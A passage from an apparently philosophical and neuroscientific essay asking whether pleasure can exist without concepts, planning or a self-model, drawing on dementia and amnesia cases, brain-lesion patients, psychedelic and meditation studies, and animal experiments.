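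Lindquist and colleagues also checked whether the patients had misunderstood the task or could not see the faces properly. Two patients perfectly sorted photographs by who was in them. All three did better when they had a sample photograph of each expression to match, and the man who had made three piles then made no mistakes. He could see that two scowls looked alike, but without the samples he didn't group them as a distinct emotion. Emotion words helped the other two less than the sample photographs did, and the woman asked what anger was.

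This experiment tested how the patients perceived other people's faces, not whether they felt pleasure themselves. A person can recognize a smile without feeling pleasure, and may still feel pleasure without being able to read faces. The results suggest that people can lose much of their knowledge of specific emotions and still tell pleasant expressions from unpleasant ones.

Even this conclusion has limits. Smiling was the only positive expression, so the patients might have grouped the smiles by shape, and the experimenters could not test whether patients confused one positive emotion with another. The patients also still used words such as "happy", so they retained some emotion concepts. Lindquist and colleagues acknowledge that if recognizing valence requires broad concepts, patients should lose this ability too as the disease progresses. The ability may also depend on where the damage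 is. In *A tale of two hemispheres*, patients with mainly right-sided damage had more trouble recognizing happy faces than patients with mainly left-sided damage.

Researchers can study the patients' own pleasure by asking their carers. In *Profiles of motivational impairment and their relationship to functional decline*, carers filled in the Snaith–Hamilton Pleasure Scale twice, once for the patient before the dementia began and once for the patient at the time of the study. *Anhedonia in Semantic Dementia* (Shaw, El-Omar and colleagues, 2021) explored whether the right hemisphere contributes to the loss of pleasure in semantic dementia. If it does, the patients may be losing pleasure because the disease has spread to regions that help produce pleasure, not because they have lost concepts.

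A total score on this scale can't distinguish these explanations, but scores on its individual items might. *Resilience and Attachment in Patients with Major Depressive Disorder and Bipolar Disorder* lists the 14 items, which include a warm bath and a favorite drink as well as reading a book and receiving praise. If all pleasure needs concepts, patients should gradually stop enjoying everything on the list. If only some pleasures need them, patients should stop enjoying books long before they stop enjoying baths.

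Case notes suggest that losing concepts can change what people enjoy. *Clinical recognition of frontotemporal dementia with right anterior temporal predominance* describes patients who lost their knowledge of flavors and bodily sensations and whose tastes in food and art changed. Nobody tested how much these patients enjoyed anything, but a change in food preferences implies that they still enjoyed food.

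### Do concepts turn pleasure into joy?

Lindquist and colleagues interpret the sorting experiment in terms of constructionism, a theory associated with the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of the study's senior authors. On this view, a person has a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, which constructionists call affect, and makes sense of it using concepts she has learned. These concepts help to create emotions such as anger and joy rather than just naming them, so people are not born with those emotions ready-made. The same pleasant agitation might become excitement before a party or pride after a race.

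Lindquist and colleagues cite other evidence for this view. Two-year-olds who have only the concepts "happy" and "sad" treat all unpleasant faces as sad. By about seven, when they have learned more emotion concepts, they can tell angry, frightened and disgusted faces apart. Healthy adults who repeat the word "anger" 30 times, until it temporarily loses its meaning, become slower and less accurate at judging whether two scowling faces match. Like the sorting experiment, these studies concern emotions in other people's faces, so they are weaker evidence about what someone without concepts would feel.

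If constructionists are right, a creature without concepts could not feel pride, or joy as distinct from other pleasant states. It could still feel pleasure, because they think valence is part of what concepts turn into an emotion. Keller's memory of satisfaction without joy fits this view well. A newborn or a rat could therefore enjoy sugar if the theory is true, though the theory doesn't show that either does.

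Losing concepts might make one pleasant feeling harder to tell from another without eliminating pleasure, much as semantic dementia seems to affect color vision. Rogers, Graham and Patterson (2015), in *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming*, found that patients could distinguish very similar colors normally but had trouble grouping colors into categories. They perceived and remembered red, green and blue normally, but did worse with the colors in between. Losing concepts seems to have blurred some distinctions between colors without making the patients color-blind.

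Basic-emotion theorists such as Paul Ekman reject this account. They hold that humans evolved a small set of emotions, including happiness, fear and anger, which people express and recognize without needing to learn concepts. Dacher Keltner and Ekman reverse the order that constructionists propose. They think we first see that a face is fearful, and know from this that it is unpleasant.

Basic-emotion theorists can argue that people with semantic dementia understand the faces but struggle with the words. Lindquist and colleagues attribute this interpretation to Miller, Hsieh and colleagues (2011). In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Miller's team found similar impairments on tests of facial emotion in three kinds of dementia, then adjusted statistically for problems with language and perception. Trouble with words explains the results of the sorting experiment less well, because that task didn't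 require them.

A better reply is that recognizing an emotion is different from having it. Someone who can't tell a scowl from a pout may still get angry. Stimulating certain subcortical circuits makes mammals attack, flee or behave in other characteristic ways, and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued from this that mammals inherit circuits for emotions such as rage, fear and play. If he was right, a rat can be angry without a concept of anger. Constructionists answer that the circuits control attacking and fleeing, and that people who call the rat angry are applying their own concept to its behavior.

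The dispute about anger has little bearing on simple pleasure. If happiness is a basic emotion, people can feel it without concepts. If they instead construct happiness from a pleasant feeling and a concept, they could still have the pleasant feeling without the concept.

### Which pleasures need concepts?

Some pleasures require concepts. A woman who learns that her tumor is benign can be happy at the news only if she knows what a tumor is and what it might have done to her. She may not need language, because with severe aphasia she might still understand her doctor's smile and raised thumb. Some jokes, such as puns, do need words, but slapstick needs only some idea of how people normally behave. Pride in a daughter's degree requires knowing what a degree is and, if constructionists are right, also having a concept of pride.

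A person doesn't have to understand anything about a bath or a spoonful of honey to enjoy its warmth or sweetness. For example, a man with semantic dementia may still enjoy the cake at a wedding even if he no longer knows what a wedding is. Concepts can affect such pleasures, though. In a 2005 experiment by Ivan de Araujo, Edmund Rolls and colleagues, people found the same cheesy odor more pleasant when it was labeled "cheddar cheese" than when it was labeled "body odor". This shows that concepts can change how pleasant a smell is, but not that a smell can't be pleasant without them.

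## Can there be pleasure without planning?

Planning means representing possible future outcomes and choosing steps toward one of them. Someone planning a birthday dinner thinks of the meal, works out what to buy and gets to the shop before it closes. Planning differs from 'wanting', since the smell of a bakery can draw a person in without any thought of what comes next. Planning depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. People with large injuries there often plan badly but seem to keep many of their pleasures. However, researchers have measured these patients' decisions much more carefully than their enjoyment, and some patients say their feelings have faded.

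### Enjoying the prospect of something

A woman who has booked a holiday may enjoy looking forward to it for months. This anticipatory pleasure depends on her ability to represent the future. If she lost that ability, she would lose the pleasure too, and perhaps a good deal of her happiness with it. But she might still enjoy the beach just as much once she got there.

Anticipatory pleasure is different from a prediction of pleasure. Someone could correctly predict that she will enjoy the beach, yet feel nothing at the thought of it. Socrates told Protarchus that Protarchus would be unable to make such predictions without calculation, but that is different from being unable to enjoy the present.

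*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes the Temporal Experience of Pleasure Scale, a questionnaire designed to measure the two kinds of pleasure separately. Ten of its items concern looking forward to things, and eight concern enjoying them at the time, such as finding the crackle of a wood fire relaxing. Scores on the first set correlate with mental imagery and responsiveness to rewards, and scores on the second with openness to new experiences. But someone answering the question about the fire probably has to remember or imagine one, so even the second set doesn't measure present enjoyment directly. The review suggests that some people with depression may still react normally to pleasant things but give low ratings when they look back or ahead. This is consistent with the results from the depressed patients who wanted snacks less in advance but liked them normally when they tasted them.

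### K.C. and the blank future

K.C., a Canadian man, had a motorcycle accident in 1981 that damaged his hippocampus on both sides, along with several other regions. Afterwards he couldn't recall a single event from his life. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, K.C. paused for 15 seconds and said he didn't know. He described his state of mind as "Blank, I guess", and compared it to looking for a chair in an empty room.

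Kwan, Craver and colleagues tested whether he still cared about the future by asking him to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later (*Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, 2011). Such choices show how much a delay reduces a reward's value. Psychologists often describe this reduction with the formula *V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *V* is the present value of an amount *A* received after a delay *D*, and *k* is how steeply the person discounts the future. If someone is indifferent between $50 today and $100 in a year, *k* is 1 per year.

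Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) report in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* that K.C.'s choices about $100 and $2,000, with delays of up to ten years, were well within the range of healthy people's. A man trapped in the present might instead have a very high *k* and take whatever he could get immediately, or a *k* of zero and choose the larger sum because a ten-year wait meant nothing to him.

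K.C. also knew that the future can be changed, unlike the past. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the first percentile for living for the pleasures of the moment. He was as prone as other people to the Allais effect, in which people are especially drawn to a guaranteed reward. One explanation is that people anticipate regretting a gamble, though K.C. couldn't name anything he regretted.

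Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, found a similar pattern in several other people with amnesia. They described future events in little detail but made ordinary choices about delayed and risky rewards. Those with milder amnesia described the future more fully when given specific, personal prompts, so some of them could imagine more than the usual single-word prompts had shown. Like healthy people, most of her patients also became more willing to wait for money when she reminded them of a coming event in their own lives. However, *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* cites a study in which amnesic patients did not become more willing to wait when they imagined how they would spend the money.

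K.C. could therefore still take his future into account even though he had lost the ability to picture it, so he is not an example of a person without planning. But his choices do not show that his planning was normal, because someone else had already laid out the options in these experiments. Organizing a dinner requires a person to think of the options and put them in order.

The evidence about his pleasure is also thin. Craver and colleagues call him calm and content, but they don't report testing how much he enjoyed food, music or company. The Iowa patients who stayed happy after watching comedy are better evidence. According to McCormick and colleagues, people with hippocampal damage generally can't picture future events vividly, or even imaginary scenes set at no particular time, though some researchers dispute this. If the Iowa patients were typical, they enjoyed the films even though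 they could barely picture what would happen to them next.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

Frontal injuries disrupt planning more directly. In the mid-twentieth century, surgeons performed lobotomies on thousands of psychiatric patients, removing or disconnecting most of the prefrontal cortex. Berridge and Kringelbach write that the patients had worse judgment but kept most of their pleasures and other feelings, "as far as could be discerned".

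Lobotomy records are weak evidence about whether patients could still feel pleasure. Doctors often counted the operation as a success if the patient became quieter or could leave the hospital. They had no standard tests of pleasure, the patients had usually been seriously ill beforehand, and without modern brain scans nobody could check exactly what a surgeon had cut. Many accounts also describe patients as apathetic or emotionally flat. Such patients may have lost pleasure, or they may have lost only drive, as some people do after basal ganglia damage, and it is rarely possible to tell which from brief ward notes.

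Berridge and Kringelbach cite Antonio Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994), among other works, as evidence that feeling is preserved after frontal damage, but the book also describes a patient with blunted feeling. The patient, Elliot, had lost part of his frontal lobes because of a tumor, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part near the midline. His intelligence was normal, and he could think of many ways to handle an awkward situation, but he still wouldn't know which to choose. After looking at pictures of disasters such as fires and floods, he told Damasio that subjects that had once moved him no longer caused any reaction, positive or negative.

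Elliot's report is evidence against any claim that frontal damage leaves feeling unaffected. It is weaker evidence about simple pleasures, because pictures of disasters don't test them, and being moved by a subject usually requires thinking about what it means. A man could stop being moved by his favorite symphony and still like honey. Elliot's case also can't show that pleasure needs planning, since his injury might have damaged separate circuits for pleasure and planning.

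Most later research on such patients has studied their choices. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks, two of which offer bigger wins but lose money in the long run. People with ventromedial damage tend to keep choosing the losing decks. Researchers often take this as a sign that they ignore the future, but in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues cite findings that amnesic people don't learn to prefer the better decks either, so memory may matter too. *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting* cites more direct evidence that patients with ventromedial damage discount future rewards unusually steeply, which K.C. did not.

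Someone who takes $20 now instead of waiting for $50 is evidently still drawn to rewards, but the dopamine experiments showed that this is weak evidence of enjoying them. It can also be hard to tell which tissue these patients have lost. McCormick and colleagues explain that ventromedial damage often results from a burst blood vessel, and the metal clip surgeons use to stop the bleeding can rule out an MRI scan.

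### Representing pleasure and causing it

Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex follows pleasure closely, which may seem odd given that pleasure often survives frontal damage. The best evidence for this link, mentioned earlier, is that activity there falls as people eat their fill of a food and enjoy it less. The food tastes just as sweet, so this activity can't simply represent sweetness. Activity in the part nearest the midline doesn't fall in the same way, and Berridge and Kringelbach think that area has more to do with monitoring and remembering the value of rewards.

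One possible explanation of the lesion evidence is that the orbitofrontal cortex represents pleasure without causing it. A car's speedometer tracks its speed, but removing the speedometer doesn't slow the car. Similarly, the orbitofrontal cortex could track pleasure that other regions produce, in which case damaging it wouldn't necessarily remove the pleasure.

The comparison isn't perfect, because pushing a speedometer's needle doesn't make a car go faster, whereas stimulating the orbitofrontal hotspot in rats does increase 'liking'. But the experiment that silenced this hotspot suggested that a region can increase pleasure without being necessary for it. Berridge and Kringelbach think that many regions represent pleasure, fewer can increase it, and even fewer, mostly beneath the cortex, are necessary for it.

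This account fits the evidence, but the lesion results have other possible explanations. The orbitofrontal cortex and the subcortical circuits might both produce pleasure in a healthy brain, and either might be enough alone. Destroying the orbitofrontal cortex would then leave pleasure intact, even though this region had been one of its causes. The injuries may also have spared the part of the region that produces pleasure, or reduced pleasure without anyone noticing.

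In a better test, people with extensive orbitofrontal damage on both sides would rate a food before and after eating their fill of it, as amnesic patients did. If their ratings fell normally, the damaged tissue would seem unnecessary even for fairly small changes in pleasure. If they kept calling the food delicious when they were full, researchers who had observed only that such patients still enjoy things would have missed a real change.

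### Does pleasure exist to serve planning?

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine think pleasure and planning are closely connected. In a chapter of *Pleasures of the Brain* (Kringelbach and Berridge, 2010), they argue that the function of felt pleasure is to give goals their value.

The idea came from a holiday in Palermo, where Dickinson ate watermelon for the first time and loved it. That evening he was sick from drinking too much red wine. A couple of days later he was thirsty and went back to the market for more watermelon, but it now disgusted him. He had apparently acquired the aversion on the night he was ill, yet he kept planning to eat watermelon until he tasted it again.

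Dickinson and Balleine recreated this experience in rats. Thirsty rats learned in one session to press a lever for sugar water, which was new to them, and then received an injection that made them mildly ill. When they next had access to the lever, they pressed it as readily as if they had never been ill. A second group, which could taste the sugar water in another cage before this test, was reluctant to press. The lever delivered no sugar water during the test, so the rats could act only on what they had already learned about the drink.

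The goal's value seems to have changed because of how the rats reacted while tasting the food. An anti-nausea drug given during the second tasting made them more willing to press the lever later, but the same drug given during the lever test had no effect. Likewise, rats that ate a food while on midazolam, a sedative that increases 'liking', later pressed more for that food. Hunger changed how hard rats worked for a new food only if they had already eaten that food while hungry.

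Dickinson and Balleine conclude that animals learn what a goal is worth by feeling pleasure or disgust when they encounter it, and that the stored value can then guide their actions without any feeling. So their theory allows planning without pleasure at the time of acting. It is less clear whether the theory allows pleasure without planning.

Dickinson and Balleine's experiments don't show that the reactions had to be felt. They concede that evolution could have used an unconscious mechanism, like a factory sensor that converts pressure into a digital signal, but they believe that it used conscious feeling. *For a science of layered mechanisms* objects to the related idea that motivation requires pleasure, because cybernetic models pursue goals without any. This doesn't refute Dickinson and Balleine, since two kinds of system can do the same job differently. But learning what a food does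 to the body also seems to change 'liking' less than their theory predicts. According to *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, it changes a form of 'wanting' much more.

Even if the theory is right, pleasure might persist when it can no longer serve its function. Pain presumably evolved to make animals protect themselves, but a patient with locked-in syndrome can feel pain in a hand that he can't pull away. Similarly, a person who could no longer form goals might still enjoy a taste that would once have given a goal its value.

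The theory would rule out pleasure without planning only if giving value to goals were part of what makes a state a felt pleasure. Dickinson and Balleine come close to saying this when they propose that conscious feeling evolved together with goal-directed action. On their account, an animal with only reflexes and habits would presumably lick its lips at sugar and feel nothing. But even if feeling evolved this way, an individual who could both feel and plan might still feel pleasure after losing the ability to plan.

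An experiment with rats could test part of this. Rats whose prelimbic area, a part of the prefrontal cortex, is damaged before training still learn to press a lever at normal rates. But their pressing does not depend on whether the food is worth having, so they seem to act out of habit rather than for a goal. Experimenters could put sugar in these rats' mouths and score their reactions. Normal reactions would show that 'liking' can exist without this kind of goal-directed action, though Dickinson and Balleine could still reply that the rats no longer felt anything.

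## Can there be pleasure without a model of oneself?

Despite his amnesia, K.C. could answer a questionnaire about his own attitudes, so he still had some idea of what he was like. A self-model is a system's representation of itself, and people normally have several. A woman sunbathing with her eyes shut can feel where her legs are because her brain keeps a model of her body. She also knows her life story, including that she is a nurse and grew up by the sea. If she notices that she is enjoying the sun, she is representing her current mental state.

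Pleasure might need one of these models and not the others. People with severe amnesia can still enjoy themselves, even though they have lost much of their life story. People who have taken psychedelic drugs describe feeling bliss while the boundary between their body and the world seemed to disappear. It is much less clear whether anyone could feel pleasure without representing their current mental state. A person who reports feeling good is using that kind of self-model, so her report can't show that she would have felt good without it.

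### Roger

Imaging studies led some neuroscientists to propose that self-awareness depends on three parts of the cortex: the insula, the anterior cingulate and the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Bud Craig gave the insula the largest role and treated it as the basis of all human awareness, including feeling. If he was right, someone without an insula should have neither feelings nor a sense of self.

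In *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) tested these proposals in a man they call Roger. A herpes infection had damaged his brain in 1980. They estimated that he was missing about 90% of his insula and 99% of his anterior cingulate. He had also lost the right medial prefrontal cortex and part of the left, along with the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides. The infection had largely spared his brainstem, hypothalamus and basal ganglia. His intelligence was normal, but he had severe amnesia and couldn't taste or smell.

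Roger's model of his body seems to work. An experimenter secretly wiped black eye shadow on his nose, and when he looked in a mirror 15 minutes later, he cleaned it off and wondered aloud how it had got there. Like healthy people, he felt more ticklish when someone else tickled him than when he tickled himself. When the experimenters secretly varied how much control he had over a box on a computer screen, he judged his control as accurately as healthy people did.

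His life story has gaps, especially for the ten years before the infection, and is out of date. He still recognized himself in every photograph that included him, even those taken decades after his amnesia began. His ratings of his own personality were as stable over a year as other people's. But he called himself introverted, while his mother and sister rated him as more extraverted. His family said he had been reserved before the infection, so he has apparently never learned that he changed.

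Roger can also describe his current mental states, and jokes about them. When an interviewer asked about being aware of each other's awareness, he replied, "I'm aware that you're aware that I'm aware." However, he wrongly insists that he can smell. He couldn't identify a lemon while blindfolded, but once the blindfold came off, he said he smelled it easily.

Philippi and colleagues barely tested Roger's pleasure. He laughed during three of the six trials in which the experimenter tickled him, but people who hate being tickled laugh too. He tells jokes and seems to enjoy them. He can't taste, so giving him sugar wouldn't reveal much. There is more evidence about feelings in general. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) found that Roger still had emotional reactions to pain. *Persistence of Feelings and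 Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (Damasio, Damasio and Tranel, 2013) reported intact feelings in another man, Patient B., who had lost the insula on both sides to the same kind of infection.

How Emotions Are Made's *Herpes Simplex Encephalitis* describes Craig's objection that Roger may have some working insula left. Philippi and colleagues looked for activity in the largest remaining island of tissue and found no sign of its usual communication with other brain regions. Patient B. is also harder to explain this way. Other regions may have taken over the insula's work, though Roger's caregivers thought he was self-aware within two weeks of falling ill. Even if they did, that would mean a person can be self-aware without an insula.

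These cases are strong evidence that feeling doesn't require an insula, but they aren't evidence that feeling can exist without a self-model, because Roger still has both. Showing that would require someone who had lost self-awareness and still felt pleasure, and the closest examples are healthy people in unusual states.

### Bliss with a fading sense of self

Psychedelic drugs can cause ego dissolution, in which a person's sense of being a separate self breaks down. In *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* (2026), Stoliker, Novelli and colleagues gave 19 mg of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, to 62 adults who had never taken a psychedelic. They recorded the volunteers' brain activity with and without the drug as they rested, meditated, listened to music and watched a film. Half of the volunteers later ranked the experience among the most meaningful of their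 lives. One described losing "all sense of self" and another called it "one of the most peaceful and profound things I could ever experience".

The researchers then measured how well a computer could tell from volunteers' brain activity which of the four things they were doing. It did better with volunteers who reported stronger mystical experiences (a correlation of 0.64 in 54 people). The correlation was strongest for pleasant feelings of unity and dissolving boundaries, and weak or negative for anxiety and confusion. So the reports of bliss are related to brain activity, but this doesn't show that the volunteers had no self-model while they felt bliss. Each questionnaire covered a whole session, and someone could have felt bliss at one point and lost track of who they were at another.

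The descriptions also suggest that only some of the volunteers' self-models had faded. A volunteer who felt that he was melding with the scanner and the floor had an altered model of his body. One who lost track of who and where she was had lost her sense of her life story, at least for a while. Neither description implies that the person had stopped representing how he or she felt.

Losing the self is not always pleasant. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect*, a scoping review, describes a standard questionnaire that has one scale for a blissful loss of boundaries and another for anxious ego dissolution. The second scale would be unnecessary if losing the self were pleasant in itself.

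Buddhist meditators report something similar without drugs. To enter jhana, a state of deep absorption, they concentrate on the breath or an inner light until most of ordinary experience fades. *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release*, an interview study, describes rapturous joy, particularly early on, as the mind prepares for absorption. One meditator said that the quick movement of thoughts and images disappeared, leaving stillness. In traditional accounts, the joy gives way in later stages to equanimity, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The greatest joy may therefore come while much of the ordinary mind is still working.

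The imaging evidence on jhana comes from very few people. Treves, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation*, scanned one experienced meditator 27 times and found three patterns of brain activity that distinguished jhana from ordinary mental activity. *Within-subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation* (2024) is another case study. Repeated scans of one person can show that the person enters the state reliably, but not how common the state is. Expert meditators also know what each stage is supposed to feel like, which may influence their descriptions.

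### Numbness, ecstasy and the self

In depersonalization disorder, people feel persistently detached from their own body, thoughts and surroundings, and some say they feel like robots. *Emotional Experience and Awareness of Self*, a brain-imaging paper on the disorder, reports that it is very rare to meet a patient who doesn't describe a loss of emotional response. If a weaker sense of self didn't affect pleasure, we might expect many of these people to enjoy life much as before.

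This is some evidence that pleasure depends on a normal sense of self, but there are other explanations. Some of the numbness may be ordinary anhedonia from depression, since scores for depersonalization and depression had a correlation of about 0.7 in *Depersonalization and depressive symptoms in two online samples*. Losing pleasure could also disrupt the sense of self, as people interviewed for *Illuminating a joyless life* reported. Or something else could cause both problems. *Losing Ourselves* traces depersonalization to situations such as torture, in which people can do nothing to stop their suffering and their brains stop treating their actions as effective. Meditators let go of the self on purpose, which might explain why they end up joyful while people with depersonalization end up numb.

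Depersonalization also involves more than a loss of self. According to *Self, Me, or I?*, patients with the condition have a weaker sense of their body and life story, but they observe their own experiences more than other people do. They may be numb partly because they watch themselves so closely.

Researchers could investigate whether pleasure requires a model of oneself by looking for people who have lost one part of the normal sense of self and kept the others. An interview described in *Relationships between depersonalization-derealization symptoms and separation anxiety in adult patients* already has separate items on the body (16), the self (16) and emotion (8). If some people felt detached from their bodies but had no emotional symptoms, that would suggest that detachment from the body doesn't by itself dull emotion.

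Unlike ego dissolution, ecstatic seizures typically combine pleasure with heightened self-awareness. In this rare form of epilepsy, a seizure begins with several seconds of bliss. Gschwind and Picard (2016), in *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures*, counted 52 reported patients and listed "enhanced self-awareness" among the typical symptoms. *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences* describes about 20 cases from Geneva and Marseille in which every patient reported heightened self-awareness and nearly all reported intense positive feeling. Some patients like the seizures so much that they are reluctant to take their medication, according to *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus*.

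These patients show that intense pleasure can accompany more self-awareness as well as less. Some of them also feel at one with everything around them, as people on psilocybin do. A person's model of her body's boundaries may be able to weaken while her awareness of her current mental state gets stronger, which would explain this combination better than a single sense of self that grows or shrinks. This may also happen to some people on psychedelics, in which case their bliss would not be evidence about whether a mind that can't represent its own states can feel pleasure.

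The seizures seem to involve the front of the insula. Picard, Mulatti and colleagues, in *Induction of ecstatic phenomena via insular direct electrical stimulation*, report that stimulating the insula produced ecstatic experiences in three patients with a different kind of epilepsy. Picard (2023) suggests an explanation in *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy*. The brain constantly predicts the state of the body, and the insula helps to register errors in those predictions. If a seizure interrupted the error signals, the person would feel certain, blissful and in perfect harmony with her body. A simple version of this idea would predict permanent bliss in Roger, who has lost nearly all of his insula, but his personality profile is normal. This may be because his brain has had decades to adjust, whereas a seizure lasts seconds.

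### Can anyone remember having no self?

People usually describe ego dissolution after it is over. Stoliker and colleagues' volunteers filled in their main questionnaires at the end of the session or the next day, when they again knew who they were. A woman who says "I had no self, and it was wonderful" is remembering the experience as hers. Perhaps some self-model stayed active throughout and let her brain store the experience as her own. Or perhaps the state itself was neutral, and she felt wonderful only a minute later, when her sense of self returned and she thought about what had happened.

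Neither possibility shows that her report is false. A brain might store a pleasure with no reference to a self and add the reference when the person recalls it, just as a photographer can look at a picture of an empty beach and say "I was there." There is also some evidence that the reports aren't simply invented afterwards. One psilocybin volunteer felt no effects until after the scan, and that person's brain activity during the scan looked much as it had without the drug.

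Asking people how they feel during the experience would reduce the problem with memory. But to answer, they have to represent how they feel, so the question may bring back the self-model that researchers hoped to exclude. Researchers could instead watch people's faces or record from brain regions whose activity tracks pleasure, but both methods are better at detecting a reaction than at showing that people feel pleasure.

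### Does feeling pleasure require representing oneself as pleased?

According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only if the mind also represents itself as being in that state. Under these theories, a brain could register sweetness, and even trigger lip-licking, without producing any feeling. First-order theories hold that processing the sweetness in the right way is enough to produce a feeling, even if the mind never notices the experience.

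LeDoux and Brown (2017) apply the higher-order view to emotion in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*. "Without the self there is no fear or love or joy," they write. Their main example is a person who sees a snake at her feet. Her visual cortex represents the snake and her memory supplies the fact that snakes can be dangerous, but she isn't yet conscious of any of this. She becomes aware of the danger when working memory represents this information again. If the information includes what she knows about herself, she is aware that the snake could hurt *her*. Meanwhile, subcortical circuits centered on the amygdala make her heart race and her muscles tense. Signals from these circuits help turn her awareness into fear, but they are not the fear itself.

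LeDoux and Brown have evidence that these subcortical responses can occur without the feeling. When an image of a threat appears too briefly for people to notice, their amygdala and body react, but they report no fear. The same happens in people with blindsight, who respond to objects they say they can't see. Similarly, unnoticed images produced 'liking' reactions in people who felt no pleasure. Conversely, patients with amygdala damage may lose the bodily reactions but still say they feel afraid.

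The evidence supports the theory's claim that feeling fear takes more than a reaction beneath the cortex, but not its claim that feeling fear requires a representation of oneself. The threats may have been too brief for the cortex to process fully. People also need to represent their own states to report fear, so without such a representation they would report none even if they felt it.

LeDoux and Brown also argue, more philosophically, that it is hard to imagine what it would be like to have an experience one was entirely unaware of. Suppose a man talking to a friend notices that he has been enjoying the music in the café. A first-order theorist can say that he enjoyed it all along. LeDoux and Brown could agree, because they count passive noticing as awareness, even if he never stopped to examine his experience. They would deny only that he enjoyed music he hadn't noticed in any way. I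 find this less absurd than it first sounds, but a first-order theorist can reply that the music may have felt pleasant without his brain separately representing that it did.

Another problem is that adding one unconscious representation to another doesn't obviously explain why anything is felt. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a 2026 review of LeDoux's later book, asks why representing a mental state again should produce consciousness, when it might just be more cognition.

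To account for hallucinations in people with severe damage to the visual cortex, LeDoux and Brown allow that someone can have a conscious experience with little or no underlying sensory representation. If Roger represents himself as smelling the lemon in the way their theory requires, then he does experience the smell, even though his brain receives no information about it. By the same reasoning, a mind that represented itself as delighted might feel delight without any of the usual mechanisms of 'liking'. The self-model would then make up nearly all of felt pleasure. Philippi and colleagues offer a less surprising explanation, that seeing the lemon reminds Roger of its scent and he mistakes the memory for a smell.

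Roger's brain damage doesn't refute LeDoux and Brown's theory. The infection damaged the insula and the medial prefrontal cortex, which belong to the cortical network they think makes experiences conscious, but it mostly spared the network's regions on the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal lobe. Amnesia is slightly harder to reconcile with the theory, because they describe the self as a set of autobiographical memories, and AC had mostly normal emotions with very little access to such memories. But people with amnesia usually still know what they are like, as Roger does, and that may be all the self-knowledge the theory requires.

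The theory may also require less of a self-model for simple pleasures than for joy. LeDoux and Brown build it mainly on fear and say that their conclusions may not apply equally well to every emotion. Fear plausibly involves a self because it is about what might happen to oneself, but the taste of honey isn't about oneself in that way. They allow for "noetic" consciousness, in which someone is aware of a fact without any thought of herself. If the pleasantness of honey can be part of a noetic state, a person could enjoy it without a life story. Her brain would still need to represent its own current state, but only in what they call a thin sense, without any concept of who she is.

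### Infants and animals

Most children don't recognize themselves in a mirror until they are about 18 months old, and a newborn has no life story. If joy requires a self-model that rich, a laughing six-month-old feels none. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that critics have often raised a similar objection about animals, since higher-order theories seem to deny consciousness to many species, perhaps all of them. *The Affective Core of the Self*, a 2017 commentary, argues that LeDoux and Brown "go too far". It cites Panksepp's work on the emotional circuits that mammals share and suggests that a primitive sense of self is enough for an emotion to feel good or bad.

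Some higher-order theorists have accepted the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued for years that most animals have no conscious experiences. Others deny that it follows. LeDoux (2015) wrote that he separated threat responses from feelings so that he could study the responses in animals, not to deny that animals have feelings. He and Brown suggest that animals may have noetic awareness and lack only the kind that includes the self. A later version of his theory, which *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* summarizes, adds an even simpler kind of consciousness that depends on the type of memory behind skills and habits. In that version, the word "emotion" still refers only to states that include the self.

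This reply makes the objection much weaker. But if a baby can have a pleasant experience of milk with a self-model that does no more than register her own state, then the theory is partly about which experiences deserve the name "joy". A hedonist would care about the baby's pleasure whatever we called it. If the theory instead implies that nothing feels pleasant to her, the reply has failed, and LeDoux and Brown would need much better evidence than experiments on unnoticed threats to make that believable. An animal with no cortex is a harder case for them, because on their theory cortical circuits would produce even this minimal self-representation.

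## Do animals without a cortex show pleasure?

Rats that have lost their cortex still play, mate, explore and learn. Rats that have lost the use of their whole forebrain still lick at sugar and gape at quinine. So a lot of the behavior we associate with pleasure doesn't depend on the cortex. But licking at sugar is weak evidence of felt pleasure, because it requires so little of the brain. Play and some kinds of learning require more, though they are better evidence that an animal is motivated than that it is enjoying itself.

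### What each operation leaves

Decortication is the mildest of these operations. Some experimenters remove only the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex, and others also remove the limbic cortex near the midline. A decorticate rat loses its cortical hotspots but keeps those in the accumbens, the pallidum and the brainstem.

A thalamic rat has lost everything above and in front of the thalamus, a structure in the middle of the brain that passes sensory signals to the cortex. It has no accumbens or pallidum, but it still has its thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem. In a decerebrate rat, only the brainstem controls the body.

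Experimenters have removed the cortex from both adult rats and newborns, whose brains can reorganize more after the operation. In 1981 Bryan Kolb and Ian Whishaw reported that the two groups were similarly impaired, so reorganization probably doesn't explain most of what rats without a cortex can do. The thalamic and decerebrate rats in the taste experiments below had their operations as adults. Neither kind eats or drinks on its own, so the experimenters had to feed them.

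### Tasting sugar with only a brainstem

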